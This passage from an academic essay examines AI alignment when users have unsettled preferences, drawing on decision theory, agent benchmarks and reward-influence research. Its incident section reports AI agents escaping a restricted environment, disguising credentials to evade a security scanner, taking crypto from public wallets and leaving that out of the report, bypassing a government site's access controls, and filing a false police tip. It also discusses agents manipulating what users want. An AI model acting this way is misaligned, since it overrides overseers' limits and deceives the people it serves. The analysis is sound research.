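If the person had no prior want, we could judge the agent by its conduct. A *procedural criterion* tests alignment by examining how the agent reached its action instead of comparing the action with a prior intent.

One such test comes from the economics of incomplete contracts, where law and culture supply the missing terms. If we treat Mara's instruction as an incomplete contract, we can ask whether the agent recognised that "clean up" left open what to do with the drafts, and whether it then looked for the missing term in sources that she would also accept. An agent could pass this test by archiving the drafts, even if Mara later decides she would rather have had them deleted.

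Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, propose judging the dialogue itself. They think that when a system can't tell what the user intends, the aligned response is often to clarify, negotiate a safer alternative, refuse constructively or pass the matter to a human. They gave four models 91 prompts they had written, which involved missing information, conflicting objectives or disagreement between legitimate stakeholders. Only 13.7 per cent of the responses handled the difficulty fully, or 27.2 per cent counting partial successes. Some failed responses looked fine, such as one that gave a plausible date without settling the definition the date depended on.

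They also model the dialogue as a decision problem in which the agent cannot observe the user's intent directly and earns a reward for *information gain*, the drop in its uncertainty about that intent. If the agent thinks Mara is equally likely to want the date or the author first in her file names, its uncertainty is one bit. Her answer removes that uncertainty, so the agent gains one bit and learns something true about what she wants.

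This measure gives bad results with the drafts. If the agent is evenly divided between deleting and leaving them, an answer that Mara makes up on the spot also gains one bit. A balanced display of the drafts might leave her undecided and gain nothing, whereas "You don't need these old drafts, do you?" would probably get her to agree and gain the full bit. When people have no fixed intent, an information-gain reward favours pressing them for an answer.

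Other procedural criteria are easier to state. *Disclosure* requires that the agent told Mara what it did with the drafts and that the choice was its own. *Reversibility* requires that she can still undo it once she has had time to think. *Later endorsement* requires that, after thinking about it, she accepts what happened. On the evening before the handover, an agent that archives the drafts and leaves her a note could meet the first two criteria, whatever she later decides. The third cannot be judged until she has a view.

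### What existing systems do

Some interactive systems already help people form what they want. Ram and colleagues reviewed 198 systems and found that a large share of them address either unsettled intent or details the user had left open. The share is probably lower among AI systems in general, because the review included only systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design.

Some of these systems ask exploratory questions, as CASEbot does to turn a vague question about one's health into a structured self-experiment. Others generate candidates for the user to react to. PersonaFlow simulates experts on a research topic, and the perspectives the user keeps shape how the idea develops. ImaginationVellum makes images from a path that a designer sketches across a canvas, and each choice feeds into the next round.

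According to Ram and colleagues, showing people something and letting them react has become the usual way to settle an intent of any kind, partly because candidates are now so easy to generate. But the system then influences the result. They observe that "a different candidate set would have produced a different intent." In most of the corpus, the user and the system jointly determine the intent the system acts on.

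Few of the systems keep track of this. CoExploreDS, which generates problems and solutions for designers, is an exception, because it marks which party wrote each part. Without such a record, Ram and colleagues warn, people can acquire *induced intents*, where they come to believe that the system's suggestion was their own idea. They would also have systems respond to how committed the user is, which almost none do now. A system would show a preview when she probably wants something but holds the wish weakly, and carry it out only when she is committed. (A system may track more than its paper mentions, and for most of the corpus only one researcher coded each paper.)

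If Mara's agent worked like most of these systems, it could suggest deleting the drafts and she could answer "sure, probably". The next morning, there would be no record that the idea had been the agent's or that she had been half-hearted about it.

### The triviality objection

If the target is whatever Mara wants after the exchange, the agent can meet it by changing what she wants. Suppose that deleting the drafts is the quickest way to finish the job. The agent tells her that they are clutter and will confuse her colleague, and doesn't mention the calibration step. She agrees, and it deletes them. Because she now wants the drafts gone, the agent has done what she wants. The agent that showed her three drafts has also done what she wants, so a developer can't use this test to choose which of the two to build.

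The objection doesn't apply to the settled part of the task. Before the conversation began, Mara already wanted the raw data kept, so an agent that talked her out of it would have changed an existing want. But the view was meant for the unsettled part, where there is no earlier want to protect.

If we look only at where a conversation ends, we also miss how the people in it came to agree. *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (2026) examines dialogues in which two people refer to landmarks that they may not see alike. It separates *negotiated* agreement, where someone changes their reading after an explicit check, from *accommodated* agreement, where someone changes it silently. In one kind of mismatch, 11.9 per cent of the agreed references were negotiated and 1.1 per cent were accommodated, yet both are usually coded as "aligned". These agreements were about landmarks, not wants,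 but we could miss the same difference in a conversation with Mara.

### Why no objective is neutral about influence

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined how far a better objective can keep an agent from steering what a person wants. Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice, in which a reward function scores each step. In their version, the person's reward function can change, and the agent's actions can change it. They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no way of behaving is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

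Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would love them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his present standards, and each one after that scores 100 by his new standards. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it looks at least three steps ahead.

The same thing happens with Mara's table. So far the agent has chosen between deleting, archiving and leaving the drafts, and she has decided whether tidiness or the record matters more. If the agent can influence her decision, it also chooses the row. If it maximises her satisfaction at the end, it will aim for the table's highest number, the 10 for deleting the drafts when tidiness matters more. It will persuade her that the record doesn't matter and then delete the drafts. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language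 models on human feedback resembles this objective, because people rate a response after it has affected them.

They compared eight objectives and found a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It can pay to change her early and collect the higher ratings later |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any change that makes her easier to please is worthwhile |
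| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock her in, or still push her away from where she began |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | The system can't help her do better than that, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the system leaves her development unchanged | It often permits little except inaction |
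| Myopic reward | The person's on the next step only | It can still favour clickbait, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One evaluation chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every one she could come to have, none of which may rate the result below inaction | It often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD is the most cautious attempt to allow only influence that is clearly good. For Mara's drafts, inaction means leaving them, which is worth 0 if she comes to favor tidiness and 9 if she comes to favor the record. Archiving them is worth 8 and 7 respectively. The rule forbids archiving because a record-minded Mara would rate it below inaction. Of the three options, it permits only leaving the drafts.

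The initial-reward objective has a different problem in Mara's case. The model gives every state of the person a reward function that scores each outcome, but Mara has no such scores for her drafts at the start. A modeller could add an undecided state, but would have to invent its scores.

Carroll and colleagues explain why a cleverer formula may not help. Suppose we keep all of Bob's numbers but change the story, so that he comes to enjoy exercise he had dreaded. Many people would then approve of the influence that had seemed objectionable. Both stories have the same formal structure, so we can't use it to tell which influence is legitimate.

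They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of what is best for someone who changes. Later work has looked outside the person's rewards for a way to judge what is best. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Carroll co-wrote, replaces preferences with the norms of a good assistant. Kanwal and Tran keep changing preferences in the model, accept that influence is unavoidable and set conditions on it. They concede that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements.

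### Whether the replies bring a fixed standard back

Supporters of co-construction can answer the triviality objection by limiting how much the agent may influence its user. Suppose Mara, left alone, would have been equally likely to choose tidiness or the record, and the agent's talk of clutter raises the chance of tidiness to 0.9. If the limit is a shift of 0.1, the agent fails because it caused a shift of 0.4, and we can tell this without knowing what she wanted.

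But showing her the calibration step might lower the chance of tidiness to 0.1, also a shift of 0.4. A limit on the size of the influence treats informing her and misleading her alike. The condition of epistemic integrity separates them, because the talk of clutter leaves her with a false belief about the final version, whereas seeing the three drafts corrects one. This brings back a fixed standard, whether her beliefs about the folder are true, but a defender of co-construction can accept it because it isn't a fact about what she wants. Someone also has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They think a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where a person's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination.

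Records of who proposed what make the two exchanges easier to tell apart. A log could show that the agent suggested deletion before Mara had seen a draft, and that she replied "sure, probably". It would also keep her from later remembering the idea as her own. However, people often adopt others' suggestions, and a wish that began as a colleague's idea can be entirely one's own. The log is evidence of how Mara came to want something, but someone still has to decide which ways of coming to want something are acceptable. The log also leaves out options the agent never offered, unless the agent has to record those too.

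An assistant can influence what a person ends up endorsing, so requiring Mara's endorsement after reflection may not leave the final decision to her. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health instead. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement from the person's final preferences, so Alice's assistant would meet their endorsement condition. Only the limits on influence and false belief could rule it out.

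We could ask for a stronger endorsement, which Mara gives after the agent has left the conversation, knowing how it persuaded her and with the alternatives in front of her. If there is already a fact before the exchange about what she would endorse under those conditions, then the agent can be right or wrong about it, and the target existed before the exchange. If there is no such fact, because her reflection could end either way depending on which draft she happens to reread, then her endorsement shows only that she accepts the outcome of this exchange. The check is still useful because it catches agents whose users object once they learn how they were persuaded.

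So each reply relies on something from outside the exchange, whether the truth about the folder, a rule about acceptable persuasion or the conditions for fair reflection. If Mara and the agent worked out those standards together, the agent could steer her on them too. Some of the standards may already be second-level wants of hers, which Christiano's definition covers. For example, she would presumably mind being misled, whatever she thinks about the drafts. If she has no settled want about, say, the order in which the agent presents her options, a developer or a social norm has to supply the standard.

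Christiano's definition becomes easier to apply once the exchange is over. Mara has told the agent to keep any draft that explains something the final version leaves out. If the agent knowingly deletes such a draft, it isn't trying to do what she wants, even though she only came to want this a few minutes earlier.

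## Can indifference be told apart from an unresolved preference?

Any reasonable order of subfolders would suit Mara, but she hasn't decided what to do with the old drafts, and an agent that chose for her would be making a decision that belongs to her. If the agent asked her about each, she might shrug both times, so it may not be able to tell her indifference from her unresolved preference.

### The small-improvement test

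Decision theorists write x ≽ y when a person finds x at least as good as y. She is indifferent between x and y if x ≽ y and y ≽ x, and she prefers x if only x ≽ y holds. Her preferences are *complete* if at least one of the two relations holds for every pair of options, and *incomplete* if neither holds for some pair. If you ask her which of two options she prefers, she may say "neither" both when she is indifferent and when neither relation holds.

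The small-improvement test separates the two cases. Suppose Mara prefers neither archiving the drafts nor leaving them where they are.

1. The agent improves one option slightly. It offers to add an index to the archive, and Mara would rather have an archive with an index than one without.
2. It asks her to compare the indexed archive with leaving the drafts.
3. If archiving and leaving had been exactly equal for her, the index would tip her towards archiving, because anything better than one of two equal options is also better than the other. If she still has no preference, the options were not equal and her preference is incomplete.

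The ten cents on the tram fare worked in the same way. On the invented values for Mara's drafts, an index worth 1 to her gives this result:

| Option | If tidiness wins | If the record wins |
|---|---|---|
| Archive the drafts | 8 | 7 |
| Archive them with an index | 9 | 8 |
| Leave the drafts | 0 | 9 |

Leaving the drafts is still best if the record wins, so she remains undecided. An index worth more than 2 would put archiving ahead in both rows, so she would choose it, and the agent might wrongly conclude that she had been indifferent. If the improvement were too small for her to notice, even an indifferent Mara would ignore it. So the test needs an improvement of the right size, and the agent doesn't know that size in advance.

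The third step also assumes that her preferences are consistent with one another. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out which rationality conditions these arguments need to reveal incompleteness. Someone might see no difference between neighbouring options in a long series and still prefer the last to the first. She could then fail the test even though she has an answer for every comparison.

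Mara might also have a preference she hasn't worked out yet. The test is more informative if she already knows what is in the drafts, because then she can't be hesitating just because she doesn't know the facts.

Even when a small improvement to one option clearly fails to tip a person's choice, there are two possible explanations. She may lack a preference that she could still form, or the options may be on a par in Ruth Chang's sense, in which case nothing is missing from the comparison. The test can't distinguish these explanations because both predict the same result. Either way, the agent would be wrong to treat the options as interchangeable.

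### Reading the difference from choices

Economists usually infer preferences from what people choose. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that this is straightforward if preferences are complete and more complicated if they aren't. Someone who must choose between two options will pick one even if she can't compare them, so her choice looks like a preference.

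Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that choices may still reveal whether a person is indifferent or undecided. They compare her choices across several menus, letting her pick more than one option from each. Suppose Mara ticks every option that nothing else on the menu beats. Offered archiving and leaving, she ticks both. The agent then adds archiving with an index, which she prefers to plain archiving. If she was indifferent between the first two options, the new one beats both and she ticks it alone. If she was undecided, it beats plain archiving but not leaving, so she ticks the indexed archive and leaving.

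Their criterion generalises this. An indifferent person takes or rejects two options together whenever both are available. An undecided person takes only one of them from some menu that contains both, but takes the other from a different menu that also contains both.

Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, shows that the criterion isn't robust. If Mara always ticks two options together, her choices are equally consistent with indifference and with being unable to compare the two. Eliaz and Ok assume a condition called regularity, under which anyone undecided between two options can rank some third option against one of them but not the other. According to *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016), this condition alone doesn't restrict the choices a person could make, so we can't check it by watching Mara choose. Within this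 framework, her choices can rule out indifference but can't establish it.

Gerasimou's own criterion applies to someone who chooses only when one option is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise waits. She is indifferent between two options if she always takes or rejects them together, and undecided if she never takes either while the other is available. The criterion is robust because if her indifference became indecision, she would wait instead of choosing. An agent could use it by offering Mara a "decide later" button, as long as she doesn't press it just because she's busy.

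### How well experiments separate the two

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let participants choosing between lotteries pay a small cost to postpone committing. Someone who is indifferent gains nothing by waiting, so she shouldn't pay for it. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) object that this follows only if we assume a link between incomplete preferences and wanting to keep one's options open. A person might pay to wait for other reasons.

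The psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found in 1992 that people are more likely to put off a choice when it is hard. They asked people to imagine passing a shop with a one-day sale on CD players. When the shop offered a popular Sony at a low price, 34 per cent said they would wait. When it also offered a better and more expensive Aiwa at a discount, 46 per cent said they would wait. When the second player was instead an inferior one at full price, only 24 per cent did. So the conflict between two good options made people wait, rather than just having a second option. But the purchases were imaginary, and people who waited may have hoped to learn more about CD players.

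Cettolin and Riedl ran something close to a small-improvement test. Participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. One urn held an unknown mixture of red and black balls. The other held a known mixture, which changed by five balls from one decision to the next, over 21 decisions. Participants could pick either urn or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the choice to a fair random device. Someone who values the urns equally in one decision should prefer one of them in the next, so standard theories with complete preferences predict that people tick that option at most once. Of the 35 participants left after excluding those who had made clearly bad choices, 48 per cent ticked it at least twice.

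In a second experiment, Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a guaranteed €7.50, and 90 per cent of participants ticked the indifference option at most once. This makes it unlikely that the repeated ticks were slips or that people couldn't see small differences. But it also suggests that participants were mostly unsure what was in the urn, rather than what they wanted. Mara, by contrast, could read every draft and still be undecided. The option's label was also poor, because participants could express indecision only by claiming indifference.

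In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let people report indifference separately from an unresolved preference. Their 639 online participants compared pairs of gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. They could rank either gamble higher, say that they ranked the two "exactly the same", or say that they didn't know how they ranked them. To encourage people to answer carefully, Nielsen and Rigotti used the answers to estimate each participant's preferences, and could pay participants based on which of two other gambles the estimate predicted they would choose. The estimate excluded the "don't know" answers.

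In this experiment, 39 per cent of participants said "don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3 per cent of comparisons. They seem to have distinguished "don't know" from "exactly the same". Almost everyone said "exactly the same" when comparing a gamble with itself, and people took longest over the comparisons they answered "don't know". Uncertainty about the facts doesn't seem to explain these answers. Among participants who were sure how likely a verb was, 36 per cent still said "don't know" at least once, and when Nielsen and Rigotti told a new group the exact probability, the overall share hardly changed.

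This seems to conflict with Cettolin and Riedl's second experiment, in which the repeated ticks nearly disappeared when people knew the odds. Both results could be right if the gaps in people's preferences are real but narrow. A change of five balls might then be enough to make most people prefer one option.

People probably don't report every gap in their preferences, even when they can answer "don't know". The same participants also made the comparisons without the "same" and "don't know" answers, and 95 per cent of them chose the opposite of a preference they had stated with all four answers available at least once. These reversals were most common on the questions where other participants were most likely to say "don't know". Nielsen and Rigotti take this as evidence of gaps that people hadn't noticed, though they accept that some reversals could be mistakes. With more complex and ambiguous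 gambles, 76 per cent of participants said "don't know" at least once. The drafts in a folder are probably harder to compare than any of these gambles.

Gerasimou tested whether choices alone could distinguish indifference from indecision. He analysed 273 participants choosing from 50 menus of gift-card pairs, each worth £20. They could pick several pairs from a menu, and about half of them could also decline to choose for now at a cost of 30p. He then checked which of three models best fitted each person's choices. About 34 per cent fitted complete preferences well, and 22 per cent fitted one of two models with incomplete preferences. In nearly two thirds of that 22 per cent, or roughly one participant in seven overall, he could identify both indifference and indecision and tell them apart. This took 50 decisions from each person, and Mara won't make that many about her drafts to help the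 agent work out whether she is indifferent or undecided.

### Wang's argument about optimisers

An AI agent could have all this evidence and still have no way to represent what it shows. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents built as optimisers can't identify two options as incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. Wang calls this the *Identification Problem*, and it arises in both of the usual ways of handling several objectives at once.

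*Scalarised optimisation* uses weights to combine the objectives into a single score. A self-driving car's planner, for example, may add up weighted terms for safety, comfort and progress, and take the route with the best total. For any two options, either one scores higher or they score the same. Completeness is built into the method, so the agent can never find that two options are unequal but neither is better.

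*Pareto optimisation* instead lists every option that can't be improved on one objective without losing on another. Archiving and leaving the drafts would both be on Mara's list, since one is tidier and the other keeps a fuller record. Deleting the other team's raw data might be on it too, because that could make the folder slightly tidier still, although she has no doubt that she wants the data kept. Two options she finds exactly equal could also appear, so the list can include both options she can't compare and options she can.

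Wang rejects several apparent fixes:

- An agent could treat a choice as hard when its policy is close to evenly split between the options. But an even split can also come from equality or from uncertainty about the facts.
- Developers can train a model on many principles at once, as Anthropic does in "Constitutional AI". The training process then settles the trade-offs in advance by combining them into one reward.
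- The agent could hand hard choices to a person. That defeats the purpose of a system that has to act quickly, such as a car, and the agent must first recognise which choices are hard.
- Developers could replace the user's preferences with the norms of a role, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes. Those norms can conflict in ways that have no precise exchange rate either.

Wang proposes an *ensemble* of reward models that weigh the objectives slightly differently, each representing one permissible trade-off. The agent has a preference if all the models favour the same option, is indifferent if they all score the options as equal, and faces a hard choice if they disagree. Two models based on the rows of Mara's table would disagree about archiving and leaving, and an index worth 1 wouldn't change that, so the ensemble passes the small-improvement test. Wang presents this as a concept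 and hasn't tested it.

The ensemble of reward models works only if someone has set the range of weights correctly. Suppose a shopper is indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Models that weigh apples slightly differently would disagree about the two bundles, so the agent would wrongly treat the choice as hard. To prevent this, every model would have to weigh that trade-off identically, but we could only set them up that way if we already knew she was indifferent. Disagreement also doesn't show whether a person hasn't decided or the agent doesn't know what she decided. The ensemble can represent indecision, but the agent needs another way to detect it.

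Wang's second difficulty is the *Resolution Problem*. To resolve a hard choice, in Wang's sense, an agent must come to prefer one option through deliberation, rather than just pick one. Humans can do this by reconsidering what matters to them. Current AI systems can't revise their own objectives in a comparable way, and Wang doubts whether we should want them to, since they might then drift away from their users' goals. This problem matters less for Mara's agent because the missing preference is hers. The agent doesn't have to form a preference of its own, but it has to recognise that she lacks one and choose something that leaves the decision open to her.

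### Language models that say a choice is hard

A language model can already tell Mara that deciding about her drafts is hard. Wang accepts that the argument about optimisers doesn't directly apply to language models, because they don't choose among real options by optimising over objectives. But Wang thinks they only play the role of a decision-maker, and that no study has shown that they distinguish incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones.

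That reply matters most if we ask whether the model itself finds the choice hard. Mara's agent instead has to predict whether *she* finds it hard, which it could do without finding anything hard itself. Wang accepts that this is possible in theory but doubts it would work in practice. Records of behaviour rarely distinguish indifference from an unresolved preference, and Wang thinks ordinary people couldn't label the two reliably enough to provide training data.

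Nielsen and Rigotti's results suggest that the second doubt is too strong, since participants without special training used the two answers differently. Language models also learn from what people write, and "either is fine" reads differently from "I keep going back and forth". The reversals partly support Wang, because people can't label a gap they haven't noticed. For now, an agent's remark that the choice is hard is weak evidence about Mara, because the model may be repeating what people usually say about old drafts.

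We could apply the small-improvement test to the model's predictions. To pass, the model would have to predict that an index would not tip Mara towards archiving, but that slightly improving one subfolder order would tip her towards it. If it calls what to do with the drafts a hard choice but predicts that any trivial improvement will settle it, it is treating the options as equal.

### What each mistake costs

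If the agent takes Mara to be indifferent about her drafts, it may pick at random. With the invented values, choosing evenly between deleting, archiving and leaving them is worth 6 on average if Mara settles on tidiness and −28 if she settles on keeping a record. Archiving is worth 8 in the first case and 7 in the second. The mistake can also mislead a later agent, which may find the drafts gone and infer that Mara didn't want them.

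Attributing to her a definite ranking that she doesn't have is also a mistake, even when the agent chooses well. *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* (Burone and Decancq, 2026) argues that when preferences are incomplete, any method of comparing people's well-being that produces a complete ranking has to make a value judgement to fill the gaps. If the agent reduces her options to one score each, it makes that kind of judgement for her.

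The opposite mistake, treating Mara as undecided about something she doesn't care about, does little harm once, but the harm accumulates. Sixty questions with a burden of 1 each would add up to 60, which is more than the 35 she loses by random picking instead of archiving if she settles in favor of the record. An agent that can't tell indifference from indecision should therefore treat her as undecided only where a wrong pick would cause a large loss or be hard to undo.

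A better test would use people's own tasks instead of gambles. Researchers could ask users to delegate a job like Mara's and, for each open point, let them answer "either is fine" or "I haven't decided". They could then offer small improvements and ask a week later whether users minded the agent's choices. If the distinction is real and people can report it, those who said "either is fine" should accept any small improvement and not mind what the agent picked. Those who said "I haven't decided" should often turn the improvements down and object more often to the agent's choices. The agent would then have to predict each person's answer from the request and their files. If it could, developers would have a usable way to tell the two states apart. If both groups responded alike, agents would have little reason to treat them differently.

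## Do settled wants cover the decisions that matter most?

Failing to notice that a user is undecided does the most harm when the decision is important, so it matters how often people are undecided about important things. The high-stakes reply fails for Mara's drafts, but a defender could still say it works well enough in practice if such cases are rare.

To find out, we would have to collect the high-stakes choices that come up in real tasks and check how many the user has settled. A choice can count in the defender's favour even if she hasn't picked an option, as long as the same options would be disasters however she decided. The defender's claim would be in doubt if, for a good share of these choices, the best option for her if she decided one way would be a disaster if she decided another.

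The evidence we have is less direct. It comes from tests of agents on incomplete requests, reports of agents that went too far, and accounts of people facing hard choices.

### Requests with something missing

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a complete specification for each of 48 practical tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or setting permissions on a directory. They then made six incomplete versions of each by blurring or removing the goal (what to produce), the context (which files and sources to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do). They tested five models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees), with three attempts at each version, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent finished the work and kept to the limits in the complete specification, even if the request no longer mentioned them.

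With complete specifications, agents finished the work in 77.0 per cent of runs and kept to the limits in 98.7 per cent. The table gives the percentages for the incomplete versions.

| Request | Finished the work | Kept to the limits | Did both | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal blurred | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 |
| Context blurred | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 |
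| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Constraints blurred | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

When the goal was missing, agents usually failed to finish, which a user would notice. When the constraints were missing, agents finished about as often as with a complete specification, but none of the 2,880 runs succeeded, and a user might not notice the failures from the results. In one task, for example, a DeepSeek model produced twelve identical reports on access logs, although it had also read secret material in several of the runs.

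Agents were also least likely to ask when the constraints were missing. Huang, Li and colleagues estimated how much the questions could have helped by taking each run in which an agent asked a question and replacing its result with the same system's average result on the complete specification. On this estimate, success rose from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when goals were missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 per cent when constraints were missing.

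Mara's unstated wish to keep the other team's raw data is a missing constraint, and these results suggest an agent probably wouldn't ask her about it.

The zero is partly a result of the design, though. In the meeting task, the complete request forbids the agent to open certain protected files. The version without constraints drops both the ban and the description of the files as private, and it tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", which invites the agent to open them. The blurred version is a somewhat better test because it still forbids retrieving anything clearly secret, although it also describes the protected files as useful for the final submission. Agents kept to the limits in about half of the blurred runs.

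The blurred goals have a different problem. They are scored as if the user had an unstated want, when she may be indifferent. One complete request is for the number of lines in a file, and its blurred version begins "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file." The correct answer in the benchmark is still the line count. But someone who wrote the blurred request would probably be leaving the choice to the agent, and might be just as happy with a short description of the contents.

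Each task is based on a complete specification, so these tests measure how agents handle unstated intent. They can't show whether real users have settled the important points, because the benchmark's designers settled them in advance.

She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, use a criterion that doesn't need a complete specification. Their system checks an action before the agent takes it if the action would change something outside the agent, such as sending an email or editing a file. The action passes if its parts can be traced to the user's request or to what the agent has already found out. If the user asks the agent to request $30 from Daniel, sending him money fails because it uses the wrong tool, and requesting $300 fails because nothing supports that amount.

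An action also fails if the user's instruction leaves more than one reasonable thing to do. In their example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent pays overdue tickets. They count the payment as misaligned because the agent could also have declined the request or asked her what to do. On this criterion, the payment would be misaligned even if she turned out to have wanted it.

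To get examples, researchers had GPT-5 carry out 188 requests that lacked necessary information, and two researchers judged each run. After removing six unsuitable cases, they counted 148 of the remaining 182 runs (about 81 per cent) as misaligned. Most of these went wrong by the second step. Language models that judged only whether an action was misaligned missed 44.3 per cent of the misaligned runs on average, whereas the new system missed 2.1 per cent.

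The criterion depends only on the information the agent had, so it also applies to a user who hasn't decided what they want. But it would reject archiving Mara's drafts, because deleting them is another reasonable reading of "clean up", even though archiving would satisfy her either way. Read strictly, it would also reject putting her subfolders in alphabetical order, even though she doesn't care how they are ordered. So the 81 per cent could include guesses about unstated wants, choices that would suit any user, and decisions that weren't the agent's to make. The requests came from a benchmark, so there were no users who could be asked which cases were which.

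### Agents that went too far

Reports of what agents have done in practice bear more directly on the defender's claim, because in each case someone actually wanted something. We can then ask whether the person had not settled what they wanted, or had settled it and the agent ignored it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for long periods. Its instructions were to post its results from a public benchmark only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's own rules, which ask people to submit results publicly on GitHub, and spent an hour finding a way out of the restricted environment that should have stopped it. The two sets of instructions conflicted, but only the instruction to use Slack came from the people the model was working for, so what they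 wanted was settled. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised its credentials to get past the scanner and explained that it was doing so.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. An agent that has forgotten an instruction may still be aligned by Christiano's definition, but the user had already settled what she wanted.

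An incident from June is closer to a real gap. A research model had to update a crypto trading app and try it on a test network, where each transaction costs a small fee in tokens. According to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*, the model was allowed to deploy new contracts but had no wallet with tokens to pay the fees. It searched for wallets that anyone could open with publicly known recovery phrases, checked 362 addresses, and spent the balance of one that held enough.

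The testers may never have considered what the model should do if it couldn't pay. They could still have had a settled want about it, but the tokens had little real-world value (Grigera Naón, 2026, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet*), so some testers might have had no preference if the model had asked. OpenAI objected that the model had relied on its own judgement about harm instead of getting the account holder's permission. The model also left the source of the tokens out of its final report, which the testers can hardly have wanted. If there was a gap in what they wanted, it concerned something of little value, so this case doesn't weaken the defender's position much.

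*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a case, which OpenAI rated as critical, in which a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Whoever set the task wanted the data and presumably also wanted the model to respect the controls, and these wants conflicted once the site refused. The automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct and others incorrect, so the scores didn't consistently indicate which want mattered more. But a developer's wants can be settled even if its grader enforces them badly. OpenAI would surely have said no if the model had asked whether it should break into a government website to finish the task.

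In other cases, it is even clearer that developers do not want what their agents did. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and had submitted a federal form despite instructions not to (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*).

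So the defender has some support. In the serious cases we know about, people had settled what they wanted, and we can call the agents' actions misaligned without first answering a question like the one about Mara's drafts.

But we should expect published incidents to look like this whether or not people have settled what they want. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue with 44 entries so far, collects cases in which agents took steps "clearly against the user's intention". Forlini says that the 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page all involve a model that failed to follow instructions or did something its developer hadn't authorised and wouldn't have wanted. An agent that made a decision its user was still torn about might not fit either description.

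Suppose agents face 1,000 high-stakes decisions and go clearly wrong on one in twenty of those where users have settled what they want. The catalogue would contain 45 incidents if users had settled wants on 900 of the decisions, and 25 if they had settled wants on only 500. Every incident would involve a settled want in both cases, so we couldn't tell from the catalogue whether users had settled wants on most of the decisions or only half.

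### Important choices that people haven't settled

A standard philosophical example of someone torn over a momentous choice comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's 1945 lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*. During the German occupation of France, a student came to Sartre for advice. The student's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to go to England and join the Free French forces. But his mother lived alone with him, and he was her only consolation. Sartre argued that neither Christian teaching nor Kant's ethics could settle the choice. The student couldn't decide by the strength of his feelings either, because he could show that he loved his mother enough to stay only by staying.

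The student had settled many things, and presumably wouldn't have considered helping the occupiers, for example. But he hadn't settled whether to go or stay, and either choice could be a terrible mistake by the standards he would hold if he decided the other way. He had no option comparable to Mara's archiving. Leaving was dangerous and hard to undo, and putting off the decision meant staying for now. If he had asked an agent to arrange his next few months, it couldn't have chosen a plan that would satisfy him however he decided.

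Sartre told the story to support his view that people create their values by choosing, so we should be careful about treating it as evidence. Some of the student's doubts were about facts, such as whether he would get stuck in Spain on the way or end up in an office filling in forms. A single story also can't show how common such choices are.

Medicine has more ordinary examples. Many people with early breast cancer can choose between removing the whole breast and removing only the tumour, usually followed by radiotherapy. Long-running trials have found that survival is about the same. The choice therefore depends largely on how much the patient minds losing the breast, going through radiotherapy, or having a somewhat higher chance that the cancer will come back in the same place. Doctors call such decisions "preference-sensitive". A patient may first hear about both options shortly after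 her diagnosis, when she has had no reason to form a preference between them.

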